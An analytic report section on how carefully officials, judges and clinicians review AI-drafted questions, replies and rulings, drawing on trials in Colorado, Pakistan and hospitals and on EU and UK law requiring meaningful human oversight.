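
### Colorado's trial of drafted questions

The best evidence from a benefits agency is a randomized trial in Colorado. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran it with the state's labour department and the US Department of Labor, and report it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. The trial tested AI-drafted questions to claimants and employers, not AI-drafted decisions. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to both before ruling on the claim. Many adjudicators copied questions from a personal spreadsheet.

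The tool's first model read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics and could add her own instructions. A second model then wrote questions, each in a separate box that she could edit or delete. Both models were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that is now well behind the best systems. The department required all claims data to stay on its own system, so the team used models it could run there.

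Eight adjudicators took part, working on old claims in which the worker had quit. Each used the tool in some weeks and not in others, so the researchers could compare the same people under both conditions. The trial produced 788 sets of questions. Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management compared the sets in pairs, without knowing which had involved AI.

| | What the adjudicators said | What the trial measured |
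|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 of 8 thought the tool saved time | 4 seconds less per claim on average, which could easily be chance |
| Quality | 5 of 8 called the drafted questions very good or excellent | No clear preference between questions written with the tool and without it |
| Coverage | 4 of 8 said it sometimes or often raised topics they might have missed | 4.3 questions per questionnaire instead of 3.8 |

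In a survey, all eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. In the historical comparison, reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones the department had originally sent in 54 percent of cases, and preferred the originals in 31 percent. An agency that relied on either result would probably have bought the tool. But there were only 90 comparisons, and the adjudicators also did better than the old questionnaires when they worked without the tool. They may have been better than average, or they may have taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog.

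Feedback from the adjudicators suggests that on simple claims, the tool helped them quickly confirm that there was little to ask, while on complicated ones, editing the draft to focus on the important facts took about as long as the tool had saved on writing. Their questions were no better on average. However, two adjudicators said the tool often found topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred these two adjudicators' questions when they had used it. A result from two people is only a reason for further study.

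The adjudicators sent the draft unchanged 22 percent of the time, discarded almost all of it 1 percent of the time, and edited it the rest of the time. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the model's own in 202 comparisons. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of automation bias or of people ignoring useful output.

That conclusion is reasonable for this task, but the trial didn't plant faulty drafts, so it has no correction rate. The effort involved was also nearly the opposite of that for a ruling. Deleting a bad question took a click and replacing it took a sentence, so r was tiny. The adjudicator had also chosen the topics before she saw any questions, which gave her a view of her own to compare them with. The model predicts frequent editing when corrections take little effort, but so would people who think effort hardly matters. To separate the two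 explanations, the trial would have needed a second version in which changing a draft took much longer.

The discard rate is harder to interpret. Eight people almost never started again from scratch, perhaps because the drafts usually contained something worth keeping or because it is hard to abandon text already on the screen. A set of questions also has no outcome to reverse. An adjudicator who disagrees with one question can remove it and keep the other three, whereas an official who disagrees with a ruling's outcome can keep little beyond the account of the facts.

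### How much a doctor would have to change

A study of clinicians' replies to patients offers a more direct estimate of editing work. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) started with 146,000 exchanges on a patient portal at a rural American hospital system and used 144,000 of them to train models. They then tested the drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. The hospital system was not using AI drafts for live messages, so no clinician actually edited the drafts. The researchers instead compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently and calculated the changes needed to turn the draft into that reply.

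They used a second language model, trained on examples that people had labelled, to do the comparison. It takes each sentence of the clinician's reply and looks for matching content in the draft. Sentences without a match are additions the clinician would have to make, and whatever remains of the draft is material she would have to delete. The score combines the share of the draft she could keep (P) with the share of her reply that the draft already contained (R):

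edit-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

For example, if the clinician's reply has five sentences and an eight-sentence draft contains two of them, P is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, and R is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The score is 0.31, which Seegmiller and colleagues would read as a 31 percent reduction in editing.

Their best result was 0.26, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described the kinds of content clinicians usually include. A small model they had trained reached 0.25. The adapted small models averaged at most about 0.15 on replies that clinicians had actually sent through the portal, often in a hurry.

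The low scores seem less serious given that clinicians also scored low against each other. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 0.24. A colleague's reply would therefore need about as much editing as the best model's. Much of the measured editing must be personal preference, such as which symptoms to ask about or whether to include emergency advice that the patient may not need.

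The score also gives additions and deletions equal weight. Gemini's best drafts contained 43 percent of what the clinician wanted to say, but she would have had to delete 80 percent of the text. Deleting is quick, so the drafts may save more than 26 percent of the typing. But she has to read the whole draft to decide what to delete, which takes longer than deleting it.

Some differences were in content as well as wording. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while the small models, used without adaptation, did so in 2 percent. The models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts, and clinicians in 34 percent of replies. A doctor can't fix such a draft by trimming it, because the model has answered a question that she would have wanted to investigate first.

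Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that editing 75 percent of a message may take a doctor more time and energy than writing it herself. He guessed that editing would have to fall below 30 percent for the benefit to be substantial. These are one doctor's estimates, and the team has left measuring real editing time to later work. If his percentages mean roughly the same thing as edit-F1, even the best drafts still need about 74 percent changed, which puts them at the point where editing stops being worthwhile.

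Taken literally, that would also make a competent colleague's reply worthless as a draft, which is hard to believe. More likely, doctors wouldn't make most of the changes that edit-F1 counts. Chen's oncologists barely shortened GPT-4's drafts, although their own replies were about a fifth as long. Edit-F1 measures the effort a doctor would need to turn a draft into what she would have written herself, and the oncologists did not make that effort. Some of what they left in may have been an acceptable alternative, and some may have been material they would have cut if cutting had taken no effort, but nobody has yet separated the two.

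Earlier studies also found little clear evidence of time savings. Seegmiller and colleagues cite several that suggest minimal savings, including a 2024 study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of AI drafts built into physicians' health record system. Magesh and colleagues report that in a randomized trial by Baker and colleagues the same year, clinical notes written with ChatGPT were longer and often better, but contained factual errors and did not clearly save physicians time. The models in both studies are now old. The Colorado trial found much the same with a different kind of official, although its model was not strong either.

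### Why the amount of editing is a poor measure of scrutiny

Edit distance, the amount of text that changes between the draft and the signed version, is a very weak measure of how carefully staff checked the draft. Agencies may still want to use it because software can easily calculate it for every case.

Edit distance can misrepresent how carefully an official reviewed a draft. Suppose one official reads the whole file, finds that a 600-word ruling cites a repealed section, and corrects the section number, a one-word change. Another never opens the file but dislikes the model's opening paragraphs and rewrites 150 words in the agency's usual style. A third checks everything, finds the draft correct, and signs it unchanged. Measured by edit distance, the second official is by far the most careful. The same problem appeared in Biro's experiment, where several physicians reworded wrong replies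 but left the error in.

A small edit can also matter more than a large one. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about constant nausea. The AI reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet because of the medication. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The change would be small by word count, but it altered what the patient would do next.

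Personal style also makes comparisons of how much officials edit unreliable. Seegmiller and colleagues found little overlap between competent clinicians' replies to the same patient. If officials' writing varies as much, an official whose habits match the model's will edit less than a colleague who checks equally well. Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Magesh and colleagues suggest that editing might decline as adjudicators come to trust the tool and as the tool learns from their changes. A decline would therefore not show whether the drafts had improved or adjudicators had only come to trust them more.

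The figure would mean almost nothing if officials could ask the AI to redraft. An official could replace every line of a ruling by typing one sentence of instruction, and comparing the first draft with the signed text would then suggest hours of work. If the agency kept only the last draft, the same case would show no editing. To interpret the figure, somebody would need every version, the instructions given between versions, and a judgement about whether the outcome or the reasons had improved. Colorado's blind comparisons provided that judgement for questionnaires. A benefits agency could do the same with a sample of rulings, though each comparison would take an experienced person far longer than comparing a few questions.

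Once staff know that a supervisor tracks edit distance, they can also raise it by changing a few adjectives. This takes less effort than opening the file, which is what the agency wanted them to do.

### Staff who stop using the drafts

Officials who find fixing drafts tiresome may instead ignore the tool and write their own decisions, in which case the danger is wasted money rather than careless approval. Vasconcelos et al. allow for this, since a person who finds an explanation too laborious to check can do the task alone instead of accepting the answer. It also fits the behavior of 27 health care providers who had GPT-4 drafts available in their real work and used fewer than a fifth of them. In Colorado, by contrast, adjudicators almost never abandoned a draft.

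Part of the difference may be that the adjudicators were in a trial of the tool. The length of the text probably matters more for rulings, because an official who ignores a draft spends an extra three hours writing, while a doctor spends perhaps two extra minutes. Studies of patient messages therefore likely understate how tempted officials are to sign a draft rather than start again.

With the invented figures, signing a draft unread takes an official 40 minutes on average, because one case in ten comes back. Checking it and fixing the errors she finds takes 46.8 minutes, including the time spent on errors she misses. Writing the ruling herself takes 180 minutes, even if she makes no mistakes. By this rough estimate, drafts would have to be wrong about 60 percent of the time before writing every ruling by hand became the fastest choice, and an agency would presumably have withdrawn the tool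 long before then.

Officials may still abandon drafts selectively. A referee who knows from the hearing that a case depends on one witness's honesty might write that ruling herself and accept drafts for late filings. This would sensibly leave the hardest cases with the person who heard the evidence, but it would also make simple comparisons of override rates misleading, because the tool would handle only the easy cases.

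An agency can easily notice when staff abandon the drafts, because the drafts go unused and the expected savings don't appear. Acceptance without checking is harder to notice because the savings do appear. Both can happen in the same office, since an official has to check some drafts to learn that they take a lot of work to fix, and a colleague who signs them unread won't learn this.

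## Whether workload, training and checking matter more than format

Suppose two benefit offices use the same AI tool. In the first, officials have an hour per appeal and some practice at finding errors. They note their own view before opening the tool's output, and they know that a senior colleague will recheck one ruling in ten. In the second, officials have ten minutes per appeal, no training and no later check. Most people would expect the first office to correct more wrong outputs, whether the tool produces scores or drafts.

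Time per case, training, the order of work and later checks may determine how well staff review, whether the tool produces a risk score or a drafted decision. If so, an agency can apply its evidence about scores to drafts, but only while those conditions stay the same.

The evidence on time is mixed. A compulsory pause helped the Chinese judges in Liu's study, but Dutch judges' reliance on their assistants was not clearly linked to time pressure, and the doctors in Kayser's study spent longer on written explanations without becoming more accurate. Extra time probably helps only if officials spend it on the file, which may depend on their training.

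### Pakistan's JudgeGPT experiment

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a nationwide experiment they ran with Pakistan's judiciary, in which training was central. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that used OpenAI's now-old GPT-4 models and could search 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Judges could open footnotes in its answers to read the sources. The 1,559 participants were about half of Pakistan's trial judges. They came from 118 districts and each decided an average of 115 cases a month.

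The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One group received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, with six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks and exercises in research, summarizing, drafting and checking sources. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The control group took only the general course.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge, compared with control | Extra prompts per judge, compared with control |
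|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training on the tool | 1,197 | about 56 | about 212 |
| JudgeGPT and general course | 180 | about 10 | about 25 |
| General course only | 182 | not applicable | not applicable |

Among judges with the same tool, those trained to use it sent more than eight times as many prompts as those who weren't. This is good evidence that training affects how staff work with a language model, but it isn't evidence that trained judges reviewed the answers more carefully, because a judge who sends 200 prompts could check all of the answers or none.

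The training also changed what judges asked for. In their introduction, Mehmood and colleagues say that it shifted use from generating full texts to improving and summarizing text. Their detailed results show that trained judges made more requests to improve or summarize text, but don't include a fall in full-text generation. Trained judges also asked fewer open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce invented answers.

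In nearly 60 percent of all prompts, judges asked for information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, judges left part of the substance to the model, for instance by asking which decision was right or requesting an order with little guidance. Training seems to have increased the share of prompts in which the judge had decided first. A judge who decides first would be less likely to anchor on the model's outcome, but could also use the model to justify a mistake.

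The experiment is best known for its effect on output. In a district with median exposure, about 20 percent of judges had received the tool and the training on it early in the rollout. Courts there resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no such judges, equal to 6.3 percent of the average district's total. Trained judges did not report working longer hours.

This result can't show whether the tool or the training raised output. The court records end in December 2024, and the two groups on the general course did not start until February 2025. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts that had many early-trained judges with districts that had few, and had no output figures for judges who had the tool but only general training.

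The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of a district's judges produced all the extra cases, each would have to resolve roughly 32 percent more than before. Yet trained judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, about one for every five cases they would usually resolve in that time. The tool may have saved a lot of time on a few long judgments. But the estimate could be too high, because the records cover less than a year after the first training.

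### Why fewer appeals need not mean better rulings

Faster work could have meant more mistakes, so Mehmood and his co-authors looked at appeals. A 20-percentage-point rise in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. That drop is less than 1 percent of the average rate, and it was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections. The safest reading is that appeals did not increase.

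Even a clear fall in appeals would not show that more rulings were right. People decide whether to appeal partly on the strength of the reasons they receive, and a language model can improve those reasons without improving the outcome. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 rulings, 50 are wrong, and 20 people appeal against wrong rulings and 30 against correct ones, making 50 appeals. A drafting tool then makes the reasons more convincing but raises the number of wrong rulings to 80. In the next 1,000 rulings, 20 people again appeal against wrong rulings, and 28 appeal against correct ones. Appeals have fallen from 50 to 48, while wrong rulings have risen by 60 percent.

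Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but Pakistan's appeals take years. They would still cover only the cases that somebody appealed.

The researchers also measured writing quality, using about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted through the courses. A GPT model compared opinions the same judge had written before and after the training on clarity, facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. It rated the later opinion better in 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had the tool and training on it, against 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers, who didn't know which opinion came first, agreed with the model's ratings 70.6 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

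But comparing two texts can't show whether either reflects the evidence accurately. A ruling against the warehouse worker could state the facts clearly and apply the rule well but leave out her doctor's letter. A lawyer who had never seen the file might rate it above a clumsily written ruling that considered the letter.

Using JudgeGPT is also a different task from reviewing a finished draft. Judges opened the chatbot when they wanted help and chose what to ask, whereas a Nevada referee will receive a complete ruling that includes an outcome. The researchers did not plant errors in JudgeGPT's answers or give another group a risk score, so the experiment did not measure how often judges correct errors in either format.

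### Judges who decide before the draft arrives

Some judges avoid being anchored by a drafted outcome by deciding first. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft his ruling after he has decided, in areas of law he knows well (Wu, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, 2026). Sir Colin Birss, an English judge, had ChatGPT write part of a judgment in 2023. He says he already knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable one (Legal Cheek, *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)*, 2026). Both judges could check the output against what they knew independently, as could the hotline workers in Allegheny County who opened the original records.

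Elsewhere, it is less clear whether judges form a view before reading the draft. In March 2026, Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a one-year pilot of a tool from Learned Hand, a legal start-up, limited to certain civil motions. Samantha Jessner, a judge testing it, told Wu that she uses it to find the controlling authorities on a question. She also uses AI to help draft rulings but does not rely on it to decide. That description would fit whether she formed her view before reading the draft or while reading it. Christopher Patterson, who heads a circuit court in Florida, described starting with a draft and adding facts and case law. This saves time, but the draft may influence which facts and cases he looks for.

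American federal judges still rarely draft rulings with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). The survey was sent to a random sample of 502 judges, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, more than 60 percent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily.

| Use of AI | Share of the 110 judges who answered |
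|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. The true shares may be higher, since some judges may not want to admit to these uses and fewer than a quarter of the sample replied. Judges may also be signing AI text without knowing it, because several did not know how their staff used the tools. About a quarter had no official policy on AI in their chambers.

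The survey did not measure how carefully judges check drafts, but it does show that courts have been slow to provide the training that made such a difference to use in Pakistan. Of the judges, 45.5 percent said court administrators had offered them none, and another 15.7 percent weren't sure. Most of those who recalled an offer had attended, so reluctance among judges does not seem to be the main obstacle.

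### Copilot in British immigration tribunals

British immigration tribunals have divided the work differently. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that judges there have learned to use a restricted version of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. It can outline a case, summarize the evidence, list the issues in dispute and put them into a decision template. The judge must do the analysis, and can then ask Copilot to check her decision against the evidence and submissions for anything she has left out.

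In this last step, the judge writes the reasoning and the model checks it for gaps, which reverses the task in Nevada. This could be a good way to find omissions, which are hard for a person to notice in somebody else's draft. However, if Copilot compares the decision with its own earlier summaries, it may miss whatever they left out. The list of disputed issues can also affect the decision, even though it contains no outcome. If it leaves out the claimant's health, the judge may not think to analyse that issue.

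The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires judges to always read the underlying documents and holds them personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that current public chatbots do not reason convincingly. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, limits AI to supporting judges' decisions. According to Legal Cheek, it also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work.

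A judge who followed all these rules would review AI text thoroughly, but the rules don't set aside time for it. The immigration tribunal had 139,000 open cases in early 2026, up 86 percent in a year, and appeals took 58 weeks on average, according to a report from EIN, an immigration law information service. Judges there must issue decisions within two weeks of a hearing. If how well people review depends on their working conditions, the caseload could matter more than the instruction to read everything.

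### Experiments on committing to an answer first

Several experiments have tested whether people use AI advice better if they answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to find substitutes for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these three designs led to less over-reliance than simply showing people the suggestion with an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that chose software by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective design.

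In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. If the same happened in a benefit office, its override rate would rise, perhaps with no fall in final errors.

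These results suggest that people who have committed to an answer often keep it, as does the laboratory bail experiment, where participants rarely revised their predictions. This is useful when they are more accurate than the tool, but harmful when the tool is more accurate.

All three experiments used short pieces of advice, such as a suggested ingredient or a predicted risk. The closest test with full text is less encouraging, since the oncologists in Chen's study stayed close to GPT-4's drafts even after writing their own replies. A reviewer may easily notice that advice contradicts her answer when the advice is one word or number. But a two-page draft can support her outcome while changing the facts, the emphasis or the legal basis, and she may never notice the conflict.

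In the warehouse case, an official might write "allow the appeal" and then receive a draft that dismisses it. The obvious conflict gives her a reason to look again. But if the draft also allows the appeal and rests on a repealed rule, her note won't help her notice the error. It would be more useful to write down the rule and the two or three facts she thinks decisive, though this takes longer and nobody seems to have tested whether it improves the review of a complete ruling.

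### Checks after the official has signed

A later check can catch what the reviewer missed. Wu describes filings by two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, that cited non-existent cases and contained false quotations. The judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors and told the judges, who corrected the filings.

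Those lawyers knew the cases and had a reason to read every line. A person appealing a benefit refusal may have no lawyer and may not recognize a false citation or know that the official used AI. British judges don't generally have to describe how they prepared a judgment. One tribunal judge, McNall, chose to disclose that he had used AI to summarize documents, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*. Without such disclosure, people on the losing side can't know to look for mistakes typical of language models.

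An agency can also recheck rulings itself. Suppose officials let 60 wrong rulings through in every 1,000, and a supervisor rechecks a random tenth of all rulings. Even if she finds every error in her sample, she corrects only about six. Most of the audit's benefit would therefore have to come from officials checking more carefully because they expect consequences for missed errors. This could work for scores as well as drafts, but a supervisor who reads only the signed ruling is likely to miss the same omissions as the official.

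### What the law asks of the reviewer

European law makes human review important but specifies little about how to do it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply, for example, where a law authorizes the decision and provides safeguards. An agency whose officials never really review the tool's output therefore needs one of these exceptions to act lawfully.

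The EU's highest court applied Article 22 to scores in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to say.

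When an agency drafts decisions with its own model, the gap that worried the court is smaller because the agency can't shift responsibility to an outside scorer. But the court's reasoning still matters for drafts, because the court considered what had determined the result, not just who formally made the decision. If an official approves the model's outcome almost automatically, it would be odd for the law to treat her review as more genuine than the bank's.

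Guidance from European data protection authorities supports this. Their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The guidelines are not limited to scores, though they mainly address profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also uses a test of meaningful human involvement, under which decision makers must consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. An 80 percent estimate that a claimant is ineligible looks like profiling. A draft that applies the rule on good cause to her evidence is less clearly profiling, even though it settles more of the decision.

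Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping courts apply the law to facts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

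The order of work may affect which rules apply. The Act exempts some listed systems that only improve work a person has already completed, provided they do not profile people. A tool that polishes a ruling the judge has written might qualify, but one that proposes the outcome almost certainly would not. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a judge decides first but leaves all the reasoning to the model, because a judgment without reasons is hardly completed work.

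| What the legal tests ask | With a score | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer change the outcome? | She chooses the outcome herself, unless the rules tie it to the score. | She can edit or replace the draft, if the agency gives her the authority and time. |
| Did she consider all the relevant data? | Her written reasons are some evidence that she did. | The reasons may all come from the model, so they are not evidence that she did. |
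| Can she interpret the output? | She has to know what the percentage means. | The words are easy to understand, but she has to check them against the file. |
| Did the output determine the result? | The agency can compare her decisions with the score. | The agency can make this comparison only if it keeps the original draft. |

Signing a draft can meet these tests if the official has read the file, could have decided otherwise and considered doing so. A signature alone can't prove any of this. The formats differ most in the second row, because a detailed AI draft looks like a record of what the official considered even if she never opened the file. An agency would need other evidence, such as a time-stamped provisional view or a log of the documents she opened.

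None of these rules sets a minimum time per case, a correction rate or a required order of work, so the agency decides the conditions that may matter most. An official with authority and good training on automation bias might satisfy much of the wording while checking almost nothing if she has four hundred appeals to review.

### What an office's own record can predict

There is strong evidence that training and the order of work change how people use a tool. In JudgeGPT, training changed how much judges used a chatbot, and the radiologists' answers depended on when they saw a suggestion. But no experiment varied both these conditions and the format, so the evidence doesn't show that they matter more than whether people review a score or a draft.

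Suppose, though, that the stronger version is true and two offices have the following correction rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Scores | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Office with an hour per case and good training | 60% | 50% |
| Office with ten minutes per case and no training | 20% | 10% |

Format changes the rate by 10 points, while conditions change it by 40. The well-run office could use its 60 percent for scores as a rough forecast for drafts and would overestimate by only 10 points. The same figure would badly mislead the overloaded office. So if conditions matter much more than format, evidence about scores is a fair guide to drafts within the office that produced it but a poor one elsewhere, and a national average would be a poor guide for either of these offices.

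Even within one office, the forecast depends on conditions staying the same, and agencies often buy drafting tools to change them. Nevada wants its tool to cut the time referees spend on an appeal. If the well-run office introduced drafts, reduced the time per case to ten minutes and dropped its training, its correction rate would fall from 60 to 10 percent. Somebody comparing the two years might blame the drafts for all 50 percentage points, although the change in format accounted for only 10. Training may not carry over fully either, because a course on probabilities helps an official understand a score but doesn't teach her to check a draft ruling for exhibits it omits.

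To separate the effect of format from that of working conditions, an agency would have to vary them independently. It could randomly give officials in the same office either scores or drafts on the same cases, with the same time limit, training and later checks, then repeat the comparison with more time or better training. If officials corrected drafts and scores at similar rates under each set of conditions, and both rates rose sharply when conditions improved, conditions would matter more than format. If officials with an hour per case and good training still corrected far fewer wrong drafts than wrong scores, better conditions would not be enough to make up for the format.
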